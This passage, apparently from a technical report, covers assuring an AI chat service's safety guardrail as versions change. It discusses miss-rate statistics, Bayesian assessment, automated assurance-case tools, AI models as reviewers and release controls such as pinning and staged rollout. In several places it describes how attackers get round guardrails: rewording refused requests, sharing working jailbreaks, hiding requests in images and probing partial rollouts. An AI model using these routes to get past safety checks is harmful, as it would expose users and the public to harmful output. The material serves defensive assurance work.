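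The same idea gives a limit on a new guardrail's miss rate. Take any harmful request that guardrail 4.4 misses. Guardrail 4.2 either missed it too or blocked it. Requests that both versions miss are already part of 4.2's miss rate. If 4.2 blocked the request, the two versions disagree about it. Therefore

miss rate of 4.4 ≤ miss rate of 4.2 + disagreement rate on harmful requests

Suppose the company has shown that guardrail 4.2 misses at most 0.1% of harmful requests, and that versions 4.2 and 4.4 disagree on at most 0.2% of them. Guardrail 4.4 then misses at most 0.3%. The first two figures are estimates, and the conclusion can be wrong if either is wrong. By the union bound, the company can have 95% confidence in the 0.3% limit if it has 97.5% confidence in each estimate.

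For 97.5% confidence, the test of version 4.2 needs 3,688 requests with no misses. October's 3,000 requests support only a miss rate of "at most 0.123%" at that level. The comparison needs 1,843 harmful requests with no disagreements. The company can reuse the result for 4.2 in later comparisons as long as it still applies, but has to repeat the comparison for each new version.

This example doesn't support C2, because 0.3% is three times the limit. The approach is also inefficient if the company already knows which requests are harmful, because it could send 998 of them to guardrail 4.4. If the guardrail missed none, the company could conclude directly, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate was at most 0.3%.

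Comparing the old and new versions' decisions saves work when labelling takes most of the effort. For example, a guardrail may remove part of a message instead of blocking it, and a person must then judge whether the remaining text is still harmful. If both versions return exactly the same text, the earlier judgement still applies.

Live traffic is another good case, because nobody knows in advance which requests are harmful. Suppose the company runs both versions on a million requests, acts only on the old version's verdicts, and finds 500 disagreements. That is 0.05% of traffic, but if only 10,000 requests are harmful and all 500 disagreements are harmful requests that only the new version misses, the miss rate has risen by five percentage points.

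So people label the 500. They might find eight harmful requests that only the old version blocked and three that only the new version blocked. The estimated change in the miss rate is then (8 − 3) / 10,000, an increase of 0.05 percentage points. The company has labelled 500 requests instead of a million, plus a random sample to estimate that about 1% are harmful. Both counts need a margin of error, which will be large relative to such small counts. The method also doesn't count harmful requests that both versions allow, so the company has to measure the old version's miss rate separately.

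The company should keep 4.2 as the fixed reference here too, because small losses from one version to the next add up. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) calls this gradual decline "bio-creep", a term borrowed from drug trials.

A routine measure of disagreement already exists. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for weighing the cost and risk of deployed AI systems, define the drift between versions t and t + 1 as

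D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here x is a request from the system's traffic, and g_t(x) is the outcome that version t produces, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. They suggest estimating D on a regression suite, a fixed set of cases that developers rerun after every change.

Abbas and colleagues state two limits. A drift above zero can mean that the new decisions are better rather than worse, so engineers have to inspect the requests behind it. The statistic also misses changes in content when the type of outcome stays the same. If both versions return "modified text" but the new one removes less of the harmful part, D does not change.

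Using D for C2 has further problems. D covers all traffic, so harmful requests have little effect on it, and the company would need a separate figure for them. A regression suite is also not a random sample, and a vendor may have trained on it, so the absence of drift on the suite doesn't show that live requests have little drift. Abbas and colleagues recommend adding a fresh set of different requests at each update, which helps. They propose the statistic without testing it on a real system.

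### When engineers expect the new version to be better

Comparing decisions doesn't use what engineers know about the change. If guardrail 4.4 only adds a fix for one known jailbreak to 4.2, most engineers would expect it to be at least as good.

Bayesian statistics can take such expectations into account. An assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every range of possible miss rates, and updates it with test results. But hardly anyone can justify a full prior for a new guardrail, and a prior chosen for convenience can affect the answer more than the tests do.

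Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to write down only the few beliefs they can defend. Many priors will be consistent with those beliefs, so the assessor finds the one that leads to the worst conclusion given the test results, and uses that conclusion.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, applied this to replacing a system with one that engineers think is better. They had nuclear safety systems in mind, but their "probability of failure on demand" can represent a guardrail's miss rate. In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on at most 0.1% of demands and 90% sure that the new one is no worse.

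At least one of those beliefs could be wrong with a probability of up to 11%. In the worst case, the new system then fails every time. Before any tests, the assessor's expected failure rate is therefore 0.89 × 0.1% + 0.11 × 100%, or 11.1%, which is uselessly high. Tests without a failure bring it down:

| Tests of the new system, no failures | Worst-case expected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% |
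| 10 | 0.513% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% |

The first few tests help enormously because a system that fails every time can't pass even one. Further tests can't lower the bound on the failure rate below 0.1%, because the worst-case prior includes the possibility that the new system is exactly as bad as the old one and the old one is exactly at 0.1%. The claims "no worse than the old system" and "at most 0.1%" together allow this.

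So for the chat service, 1,000 clean tests and some confidence in the vendor don't replace the 2,995 tests for C2. The 0.104% is an average over the possibilities, so it doesn't show that the miss rate is probably below 0.1%. To get a lower figure, the company would need stronger evidence about guardrail 4.2. If the company were 99% sure that 4.2 missed at most 0.02%, the floor would be 0.02%, but supporting that limit at 99% confidence would take about 23,000 clean tests.

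Littlewood and colleagues show that the floor also disappears if the assessor assigns some probability to the old system being perfect. That assumption may be reasonable for a simple shutdown system, but it is very hard to defend for a neural network that attackers are trying to fool.

They also warn against using everything known about the old system's failure rate as the prior for the new one, even if the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. This prior is cautious before testing, but too optimistic after the new system passes its tests without failures. The new system might only match the old one if the old one was good, and improve on a bad one just enough to have a fair chance of passing. Failure-free tests rule out such mediocre systems more slowly than terrible ones.

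The 90% also needs to be justified, and *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) discusses what could justify it. The best case is a system with an extra safety monitor that can only add protection. If the chat service added a second guardrail after the first, and either could block a request, the pair could miss only what the first already missed, unless the company connected them incorrectly.

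A bug fix offers weaker support, because fixes sometimes introduce new bugs. Salako and colleagues suggest using the share of similar fixes that made things worse to estimate the chance that a new one has. A company with records of 50 guardrail updates, five of which raised the miss rate, could start with 90% confidence that the next update won't raise it. But experience with ordinary bug fixes would be a poor guide to retraining. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case where practitioners had put a number on this kind of confidence, and chose the figures in their own examples arbitrarily.

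IEC 61508 is much stricter. Salako and colleagues report that it accepts evidence from past use only if the system and the conditions are identical. They think this wastes useful evidence, since small changes rarely make a system much less reliable. That seems right for much ordinary software, but retraining a guardrail is not obviously a small change.

Earlier work on conservative Bayesian inference solved one special case at a time. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution to the common problem of finding the lowest probability that software will handle the next m requests correctly after a series of successes and failures. The assessor only has to say how likely the failure rate is to fall within each of several ranges.

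In one example, the assessor wants a probability of about 99% that the next 46 requests will succeed. With a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, 4,602 tests without a failure are enough. Salako and Muhammad then keep only that prior's probabilities that the failure rate is below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, or above one in 10,000. The requirement rises to 46,861 tests. The finer details of the uniform prior, for which the assessor may have had no evidence, had lowered the requirement by about 42,000 tests.

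After one failure, the totals are 9,229 tests with the uniform prior and 52,320 with the conservative prior. If the assessor's ranges are too coarse, no number of further successes will be enough after a failure. Guardrails sometimes miss requests, so a company that uses this method should work out before testing what it would conclude after a miss.

Conservative Bayesian inference is probably most useful to the chat service as a check on optimistic arguments. If a manager says that 500 test requests without a failure are enough because the new version is "obviously better", the company can calculate how certain it would have to be that the version is better for 500 requests to be enough.

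### Tests that resemble one another

These calculations treat the test requests as independent. Suppose the chat service's team had written 50 basic requests and reworded each one 60 times, making 3,000 requests. If the guardrail always gives the same verdict on every version of a request, these count as only 50 independent tests. Fifty tests without a miss support a miss rate of at most 5.8% at 95% confidence, far above 0.1%.

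Salako and Zhao examined how even a little doubt about independence affects the results. In one example, the assessor assigns a 5% probability to successes and failures coming in clusters. As tests without a failure accumulate, their worst-case confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. The fall makes sense because a very long run without failures can also mean that the tests are too easy, or that whatever checks the results cannot detect failures.

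*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes cases where a test run with no failures leaves an assessor less confident than a run with some. A practical response is to include a few requests that the guardrail is known to miss, so that if the report still shows no misses, the assessor knows the test is broken.

### Attackers do not choose at random

The calculations also assume that future requests will resemble the test requests. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that, for medical software, methods that limit errors over a series of approvals work only if the data come from the same source throughout. A hospital's data might change as its patients change. The problem is harder for a guardrail because some users deliberately try to send requests unlike the ones it was tested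 on.

An attacker sends a request, sees a refusal, rewords the request and tries again. Even if each attempt independently had a 0.1% chance of success, 1,000 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999^1,000). Real attackers can do better because each refusal gives them some information about what to try next.

An attacker who finds a wording that works can repeat it and share it. Suppose the service gets 10,000 harmful requests a week and misses 10 of them, or 0.1%. Someone posts a working jailbreak, and 100 people use it five times each. The service now misses 510 of 10,500 harmful requests, or 4.9%, even though the guardrail hasn't changed. The miss rate depends on who sends the requests as well as on the software.

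A larger random test doesn't solve this. With 361,088 requests, the company could measure very accurately how often the guardrail misses requests like those in its collection, but the collection doesn't include jailbreaks that somebody invents next week.

The test numbers can still support a narrower claim about requests from people who ask for something harmful without trying to get around the guardrail. We can also use them to compare two versions on the same requests and to detect a version that has clearly become worse. A failed test is still good evidence of a problem, because attackers can use the weaknesses that random requests reveal. But the miss rate under attack is more likely to be higher than the measured rate than lower.

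Evidence about attackers has to come from people who behave like them, such as the red team in the misuse safety case. The red team's results depend on its members' skill and go out of date when the guardrail changes, but using them doesn't require assuming that attackers choose their requests at random.

The company should therefore limit C2 to "harmful requests of the kinds in the October collection, from users who do not adapt to refusals". The top claim then no longer follows, because it covers every adult who uses the service in English, including those who adapt. The company can narrow the top claim in the same way, or add a separate claim about attackers and support it with the red team's results.

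## Re-evaluating the case automatically at every release

Each test result in the chat service's assurance case applies to particular versions, the guardrail's contract has its own conditions, and C2 covers only users who do not adapt to refusals. At every release, someone has to compare all this with the software in use. A program can do most of this comparison if the company stores the case as structured data instead of a document.

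### From a document to data

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposes safety cases that engineers keep updating while a system operates, and illustrates the idea with an aviation example. Habli's *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance* presents the method as a repeating cycle. Engineers identify the doubtful parts of the argument, monitor relevant data, analyse how the data should change their confidence in each claim, and respond by changing the system or the argument.

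Traditional practice discourages re-evaluating the case at every release. Engineers write the case at design time to get a system approved. Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, describe the traditional view that if an argument needs updating once the system is in operation, it was invalid to begin with. That standard may be reasonable for equipment that stays the same for years, but it would invalidate almost any case for a guardrail that changes every week.

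Researchers, at least, are moving away from the traditional view. Diemert (2026) writes in *Confidence in dynamic assurance cases* that people increasingly see assurance cases as models for making decisions during operation as well as design. In *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software*, Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues (2024) propose connecting a case to the software that operators use to control remote vehicles. But practical applications remain scarce, according to Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025) in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, a paper on robots that work alongside people.

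As data, the chat service's second claim might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | C2: the guardrail's miss rate is at most 0.1% on listed harms |
| Supports | The top claim |
| Rule | The upper 95% confidence limit on the miss rate must be 0.1% or lower |
| Evidence | October test: 3,000 requests, no misses |
| Configuration fingerprint | Guardrail 4.2, threshold 0.80, harm list edition 3 |
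| Review by | 31 October |
| Expires | 31 December |

A configuration fingerprint records the exact versions and settings in use when the evidence was collected. It is usually stored as a hash, a short code that changes if any version or setting changes. A program can then compare two codes to check whether October's evidence matches November's software.

### How TAIP reaches a verdict

Guy Lupo and colleagues built a program of this kind, the Trustworthy AI Posture engine (TAIP), and describe it in *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates*. Their example is RepoAudit, an AI tool that searches code for bugs. A company can use RepoAudit's findings to decide which changes go into its product, and TAIP works out whether the company can currently rely on those findings.

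TAIP separates policy, evidence and computation. The policy sets the thresholds, lists the mandatory claims, and specifies what happens after each verdict. The evidence records each test's result and configuration, but not whether the result is good enough. A fixed program does the computation. The company can therefore tighten a threshold without editing any test records, or switch to another AI model without rewriting the program.

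Lupo and colleagues write the computation as

R = ASSURE(T, π, B(E, κ))

T is the tree of claims, π is the policy, E is all the stored evidence, and κ is the fingerprint of the configuration now in use. B(E, κ) selects the evidence that matches that configuration, and R is the result for the top claim. The steps are:

1. TAIP takes the fingerprint of the current configuration.
2. For each test at the bottom of the tree, it admits a stored result only if the scope, configuration, origin, age and integrity of the result all meet the requirements. It keeps the other results on file but does not count them.
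3. It averages the admitted results for each test, which are numbers from 0 to 1.
4. It works up the tree, giving each higher claim a weighted average of the scores below it.
5. It gives each claim a verdict, which is separate from the score.

The verdict is "inconclusive" if required evidence is missing or doesn't match, and "fail" if a mandatory claim fails or a score is below its threshold. A claim that passes overall despite a problem in an optional part gets "pass with exceptions", and the exceptions stay attached to the top claim's result. Anything else is a "pass".

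The "inconclusive" result is probably TAIP's most useful feature. A simpler release script might look only for failed tests, and so approve a version that nobody had tested. TAIP returns "inconclusive" in that case, and also if it runs out of time. The policy then determines whether the release is held or goes out with a recorded exception, much like the choice of whether a guardrail fails closed or open.

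Suppose the chat service uses TAIP for its four claims, all of them mandatory, and has the gate described earlier, so C4 no longer depends on the guardrail's version. In mid-October every claim passes. The vendor then replaces the model inside the guardrail and releases version 4.4. The new fingerprint doesn't match the one on October's 3,000 results, so TAIP no longer admits them. C2 becomes inconclusive, and so does the top claim, even though C1, C3 and C4 still pass. The company tests version 4.4 and stores the results under the new fingerprint. TAIP admits them and recomputes the verdict.

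Lupo and colleagues made a similar swap, changing RepoAudit's model from gpt-4o-mini to gpt-4.1. TAIP then withdrew the earlier evidence and returned "inconclusive". In another trial, they kept the same evidence but applied a stricter policy, which changed the verdict from "pass with exceptions" to "fail".

In their experiment, a change to any property in the fingerprint voids the inherited evidence. If the chat service put everything into one fingerprint, each of the four policy files it introduced in a month would void the 3,000-request test. Each test should have a fingerprint covering only the parts that could affect its result. Someone has to choose those parts using the traceability links, which may be incomplete.

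The averages are poorly suited to C2. If the company sent guardrail 4.4 only 500 harmful requests and it blocked them all, the average would be 1, the same as after 3,000. But with no misses in 500 requests, the upper 95% confidence limit on the miss rate is 0.6%, six times the allowed rate. The rule in the C2 record therefore uses the upper confidence limit.

### What the timings leave out

For the experiment, Lupo and colleagues stored the results of running RepoAudit 80 times, 40 with each model, on one small benchmark for a single type of bug. They then changed the policy three times, and TAIP took at most 1.1 milliseconds to publish a new verdict.

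That figure is for one context, meaning one decision point with its own tree, policy and fingerprint. Over 30 repetitions, a single worker process took at most 1.62 seconds to update 1,000 contexts. Eight workers took at most 0.32 seconds. The limit, set in advance, was 5 seconds. The 1,000 contexts were copies of one set of evidence with different fingerprints, so the result is weak evidence of how long updates would take at a company with 1,000 different products.

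These times exclude running RepoAudit and waiting for the AI model to respond, which together make up nearly all of the work for the chat service. TAIP's speed is useful, but adding up a small tree of numbers was unlikely to be the bottleneck. If each test request took one second and the company sent them one at a time, 2,995 requests would take about 50 minutes.

The experiment also did not measure how well RepoAudit detects bugs, so TAIP could confirm within a millisecond that the evidence about a detector is up to date even if the detector is bad. TAIP cannot correct a wrong benchmark label or a fault in the software that translates a tool's output into evidence. For instance, the parsing fault in older versions of NeMo Guardrails could have produced false evidence with a valid fingerprint.

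A fingerprint can also stay the same when a provider silently updates a hosted model. The company therefore needs another trigger for reviewing the evidence, and the simplest is a scheduled date.

### Expiry dates and other validity conditions

A validity condition is a limit, such as a version range or an expiry date, outside which evidence no longer counts. In *R-BED*, published in November 2026, Vishal Kumar Srivastava proposes keeping these conditions in an Evidence Validity Register. Each entry lists a claim and its test, the configuration, the operating conditions and an owner. It also includes a deadline for reviewing the evidence and, optionally, an expiry date.

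The expiry date limits how long the company has permission to run the service. For example, if the outage test behind C4 expires on 30 November, managers cannot use it to approve running the service through the end of December. They have to repeat the test or end the approval by 30 November.

TAIP's fingerprint either matches or doesn't, whereas *R-BED* grades the effect of a change. The owner of each piece of evidence declares in advance which components it depends on and how strongly. The response then depends on the size of the change:

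| Dependency | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can support the existing service until a stated deadline, but it cannot support any expansion. If evidence becomes invalid, the claim that relied on it goes back to "unresolved".

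Srivastava applies the table to an invented AI agent that pays refunds to customers. After a major change to the agent's model, one of four pieces of evidence becomes invalid, one needs a retest, one needs a review and one is unaffected. A small correction to the prompt affects none of them. A record that declares no dependencies gets no benefit from this, because any change larger than a patch triggers a retest.

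The grading saves work only if the company judges the size of each change correctly. If a vendor gives a retrained guardrail a patch version number, the table requires only a review, so the chat service should classify every retraining as major.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose the policy file is a "relevant" dependency of the October test and each of the four new versions was a patch. The table reports no effect four times, although the edits together may have rewritten the fraud rule. *R-BED* does not model this, and tells companies to set their own limit on accumulated changes. The chat service could avoid much of the problem by comparing version 41 directly with version 37, the version used in the evidence, so that all the edits count as one change.

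For C2, the dates matter mostly for changes that nobody records, such as a silent update or a new kind of jailbreak that makes October's requests less representative. No formula gives the right interval. *R-BED* offers defaults, including a 90-day maximum authorisation for the highest-priority risks, but describes them as illustrations to be adjusted. Srivastava has not tested the method on a real system, and the effort needed to maintain the records is unknown.

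### Regenerating evidence after a change

When a change invalidates evidence, someone has to replace it. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, plan for this when they first write the case by adding tags to the goals in a Goal Structuring Notation diagram. One tag marks a claim whose evidence has to wait until the system is running or has changed. Others link a claim to a monitor that checks an assumption or tracks confidence in the claim. These tags reopen the claim if the assumption fails or the confidence drops below a set level.

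Each claim also has an estimate of the effort needed to replace its evidence. After an update, the team sorts the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. It ranks the invalid and uncertain ones by this effort and by importance to safety, and chooses a proof, a simulation or a manual review for each. When new evidence arrives, the team changes the claim's tag from "deferred" to "provided" and raises its version number.

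In the chat service, C3 would be the easiest to automate, while C2 takes more work because someone has to maintain the test requests. A claim about determined attackers would probably need the "deferred" tag for every new guardrail, because a red team cannot have spent weeks attacking software that has just arrived. The tag only marks the missing evidence, so until the red team reports, managers have to decide whether to run the service with that claim unsupported.

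So far, Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part of their system that works at design time. Their example is a robot that inspects a nuclear store. A program called PRISM calculates probabilities from a mathematical model of the robot, and when PRISM's results change, their software automatically rewrites the matching part of the safety argument. They still have to link the results of a second verification tool by hand.

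PRISM needs a model of the system that it can analyse. An engineer could write one for the chat service's gate, which has only a few possible states, but could hardly write one for a neural network that judges arbitrary text, so C2 will still need test requests.

Regenerating the case also does not change its reasoning. If the original argument wrongly assumed that the test requests resemble real ones, each weekly version will repeat the mistake with new numbers. Somebody has to read the argument critically, and companies will be tempted to give that job to a language model too.

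### Language models as reviewers

In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) asked four language models to review four published assurance cases, including ones for a medical infusion pump and a car lane management system. They used four review criteria and three prompt styles, and ran each combination five times, producing 960 reviews. One of the researchers then rated each review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for how informative, coherent and useful it was.

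The best combination was DeepSeek-R1 with step-by-step instructions and a worked example, which averaged 1.95. GPT-4.1 followed with 2.19. The worst was GPT-4o with neither instructions nor an example, at 3.59.

The three ratings behind the 1.95 average differed widely. Averaged over the four criteria, DeepSeek-R1's reviews scored about 1.2 for being informative, 1.9 for coherence and 2.7 for usefulness. The reviews were detailed but often not much help to the person who had to improve the case.

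The models also disagreed with each other. Yu and colleagues measured this with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 across the criteria and prompts, and was negative in nine of 12 combinations. A company that asked a second model to confirm the first one's rating would have learned little.

Some of the mistakes were basic. The infusion pump case used the label G3 for two different goals, and Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both lacked evidence when only one did. All four models missed some goals that were marked as unfinished. They also flagged supporting documents that the researchers had not given them, a problem a company could fix by supplying the documents.

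These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are far more capable, so the scores probably understate how well a reviewer chosen now would do. A rerun with newer models would help, and so would a test that measures what share of the faults a reviewer finds. Yu and colleagues didn't measure this because they had no agreed list of the faults in each case, so they rated the quality of the reviews instead. The chat service's developers could plant 20 errors in a copy of their own case, such as claims the evidence doesn't support, and count how many the reviewer catches.

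A capable reviewer can still share the author's mistakes. Britto (2026), in *Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development*, warns that when AI agents write the code, the specification and the tests, evidence that looks independent may repeat a single misunderstanding. If one model writes the harmful requests used to test the chat service, labels them and reviews the argument, it may miss the same kind of attack in all three tasks.

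### The Nimrod safety case

Automation makes assurance cases easy to produce, but they can still be bad. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) cites several recent studies in which language models write assurance cases, and notes that people may find it hard to tell the results from human work. Critics can reasonably worry that companies will have up-to-date assurance cases for unsafe products.

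The best-known example of that kind of paperwork is older than these tools. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had been judged safe in a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. In its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

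*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) recounts how the Royal Air Force left the whole safety case for the Nimrod to the aircraft's manufacturers, who took four years and charged several hundred thousand pounds. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrod had no part in the case, and few knew it existed. It was signed off during a PowerPoint session with 40% of the risks still open or not properly dealt with, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The case didn't address the lack of a fire suppression system in the bay where the fire began.

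A system like TAIP might have helped with the open risks. If each had been a mandatory claim, missing evidence would have made the top claim inconclusive, and no presentation could have changed that. But somebody has to decide which claims are mandatory. The executive summary blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. People who believed that could have marked the awkward claims as optional and received a "pass with exceptions".

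Automation would not have caught a danger that the case left out. The chat service could easily make the same kind of mistake. Suppose that in December it lets users attach images, but the guardrail reads only text. None of the fingerprints include the application, so all the evidence still matches and all four claims pass. A user can now get a harmful request past the safeguards by putting it in an image. The top claim may be false even though the dashboard shows a pass dated that morning.

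Haddon-Cave also criticised audits that checked how a case was written but not whether its content was right. An automated case could make this problem worse by giving auditors many valid hashes and recent timestamps to check. He was wary of elaborate diagrams too, having seen some that were yards long, and warned that people take false comfort in complexity.

He still supported safety cases, calling them "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", writing them in-house with the people who operate the equipment, and keeping them short. Automatic updating does address one of his complaints, that finished cases sat on shelves. But the wider evidence for safety cases is weaker than his confidence suggests. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, point out that supporters have justified the method with theory and plausible, common-sense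 arguments.

### Dividing the work between people and programs

Defenders of automation reply that people should review the logic of the argument while machines refresh its evidence. Britto wants people to set the aims, decide how much risk is acceptable and handle exceptions, while software tracks which evidence a change has made stale. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest automating low-impact claims and reserving manual work for high-stakes ones. Britto's paper is a research agenda with no working system to evaluate, but this division of work suits the chat service well. People are bad at dull tasks like comparing fingerprints every week, and comparing them could not have revealed the missing claim about images.

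The reply works only if the human review happens. When every release ends in a green "pass", people may stop reading the argument. The company can guard against this by requiring a review at least every three months, and also after a new feature in the application, a new harm list, or any harmful request that got through in an unexpected way. The reviewers should include the staff who read user complaints, since they see how people use the service. The reviewers could begin by looking for ways the top claim could be false even if C1 to C4 were all true.

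Changes to the policy also need a second person's approval. If guardrail 4.4 fails, a manager could raise the permitted miss rate from 0.1% to 0.3%, and TAIP would return a new verdict without any new tests. *R-BED* allows a claim about a rate to count as supported only if the company fixed the threshold before the test. Under that rule, the failed result stands even if the threshold is later raised, and the company must either withdraw guardrail 4.4 or openly change what it promises.

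## Controlling a release: pinning, testing, staged rollout and rollback

A company can withdraw a failed guardrail only if it has kept an earlier version and can put it back into service quickly. Arrangements of this kind, called release controls, determine which version users get and when. Suppose that guardrail 4.4 has passed its tests and is in use when the vendor publishes version 4.5 on Monday 16 November. The chat service's assurance case could include a claim about each control that the update will meet:

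| Control | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning | Every server runs exactly the versions and settings that the company approved | Hashes reported by each server, compared with the approved list |
| Test gate | No version reaches users before it passes the tests for C1 to C4 | Test results for each version; a list of every route by which a change can reach the servers |
| Shadow run | The new version copes with live traffic, and people have reviewed where it disagrees with the old one | Error and delay records; the disagreements and their labels |
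| Staged rollout | A new version reaches at most 1% of users on its first day | Hourly records of how the router split the traffic |
| Rollback | The company can restore the last good version within ten minutes | Timed drills, with the hashes recorded afterwards |

A record that somebody used a control is weak evidence that it works. If 50 versions in a row have passed the gate, the vendor may be very good or the gate may let everything through. The company can test the gate by occasionally submitting a guardrail it has deliberately weakened.

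### Pinning, and how long to wait

Pinning means naming the exact version to install, so that the software updates only when someone changes that name. LiteLLM's Docker label "latest" does not pin a version, because it moves automatically to each new stable release. A router that fetches "latest" whenever it restarts can change version without anyone editing the company's files.

A hash is stricter because it depends on the file's contents. The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the main public library of Python packages, recommends lock files that record a hash for every package. It notes that pip freeze, a common command for listing installed packages, records only names and versions. If a guardrail runs on a vendor's servers, the company can at best request a dated version and trust the vendor to supply it.

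Pinning keeps the software matched to its evidence, but attackers keep finding wordings that version 4.4 misses, and a router pinned for much more than a month may drop out of support. Version 4.5 may block the new attacks, but on release day nobody has tested it on the chat service's 12 harms. So the company has to choose between a guardrail whose evidence is getting less relevant and one with no evidence yet.

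An attack on LiteLLM in March 2026 shows why it can be worth waiting at least a few days before installing a new release. PyPI traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner in LiteLLM's build process, which exposed a credential for publishing packages. On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they searched for database passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, and sent them to an outside address. On a router, the secrets could include the key to the model provider, which would let anyone who had it use the model with no guardrail.

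FutureSearch (2026), which first reported the attack to PyPI, explains that the malicious code ran automatically. A company that installed the package only to test it could therefore have lost any credentials on the test machine.

PyPI blocked the packages 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload, by which time they had more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations in that period were unpinned. LiteLLM says the packages were available for only about 40 minutes, but at PyPI's estimate of 1,700 installations a minute, that would allow only 68,000, so the longer time is more plausible. Customers who ran the official Docker image were not affected because the image pins its packages.

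PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore any package published less than, say, three days ago. In March, a one-day cooldown would have been enough. Cooldowns work partly because other people don't use them. PyPI received 13 reports about the LiteLLM packages from users, and if every user had waited three days, some of those reports might have come three days later. Security researchers also scan new packages, so a cooldown would still help if everyone used one, but probably less.

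### The test gate

After three days, the company installs guardrail 4.5 on a machine with no production credentials and runs it through a test gate, which blocks a release unless it meets conditions the company set in advance.

In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti and colleagues propose a framework for companies that build on other companies' models. It has three components:

- Production contracts specify measurable rules for how the model must behave.
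- A regression suite groups test prompts by what could go wrong and scores each group separately.
- Compatibility gates compare each group's score with the contract and send an update to people for review if any score is too low.

The example is an assistant that writes code for web services. The contract requires a pass rate above 95% on tests of database code, valid formatting in every structured output, and no security violations. Because the gate scores each group of tests separately, better database code can't compensate for broken formatting.

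The chat service could use its 12 harms as groups, and add a group for harmless requests and another for slow or garbled replies. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) similarly recommends testing the guardrail layer separately from the software around it. But separate scores need larger tests. If the company divides 3,000 requests equally among the 12 harms, each harm gets 250, and 250 requests without a miss support a miss rate of at most 1.2%. Showing a rate of at most 0.1% for every harm would take about 36,000 requests.

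There is little evidence yet that the framework works. Chishti and colleagues tried it only in their small experiment with Claude models, whose prompts covered authentication, data validation and structured output. They entered the prompts by hand through Anthropic's website, so they did not test an automated gate or measure how many bad updates it would stop. Structured output varied most between models. One model wrote JavaScript when the task required Python, and another wrapped its answers in data the prompts had not requested. Their comparisons also mixed small and large models, and switching from a small model to a large one is a bigger change than most updates.

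Chishti and colleagues chose their thresholds by intuition and consider finding better ones an open problem. If the threshold is 100%, a model that formats 99.9% of its outputs correctly would pass a 1,000-prompt test only 37% of the time. Engineers who see good versions fail will be tempted to rerun the test until it passes. For C2, that would weaken the gate considerably, because a guardrail just over the limit has a 5% chance of passing a single attempt but about a 14% chance of passing at least one of three attempts with fresh requests.

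Edits to a prompt or policy need to go through the gate too. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, added general-purpose rules to the prompts of two small models. In the worst case, the number of answers that met the citation requirements fell from 26 out of 30 to 9. Other additions that specified the output format more strictly made both models better at extracting data. Edits could have similar effects on a guardrail that takes its policy as text.

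Commey recommends sets of 50 to 200 test cases, which are small enough to run on every change. They would catch a drop like that one, but even 200 requests without a miss support only the claim that the miss rate is at most 1.5%. The company could use a small set to reject bad edits within minutes, then run the full test for C2 on the versions that pass.

### The shadow run and the staged rollout

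In a shadow run, the router sends live requests to both versions but acts only on the old one's verdicts. This can reveal crashes, slow replies and a jump in refusals of harmless messages without affecting users. It also identifies the requests on which the versions disagree, which people need to label when they compare the two.

A shadow run can't show how users would react to the new verdicts. Attackers see only version 4.4's refusals, so they adapt to 4.4, and version 4.5 may look stronger in the shadow run than it does once attackers start to probe it. The router also ignores 4.5's verdicts, so the run doesn't test whether the router can act on them. And if the router waits for both replies, a slow shadow version can delay the real service.

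The company then rolls out the new version in stages, giving it to a small share of users and widening the share if nothing goes wrong. The router should assign whole accounts to the new version instead of choosing a version at random for each message. Otherwise, if version 4.5 has a weakness and receives only 1% of messages, an attacker who sends the same message 100 times has a 63% chance of reaching that version at least once (1 − 0.99^100).

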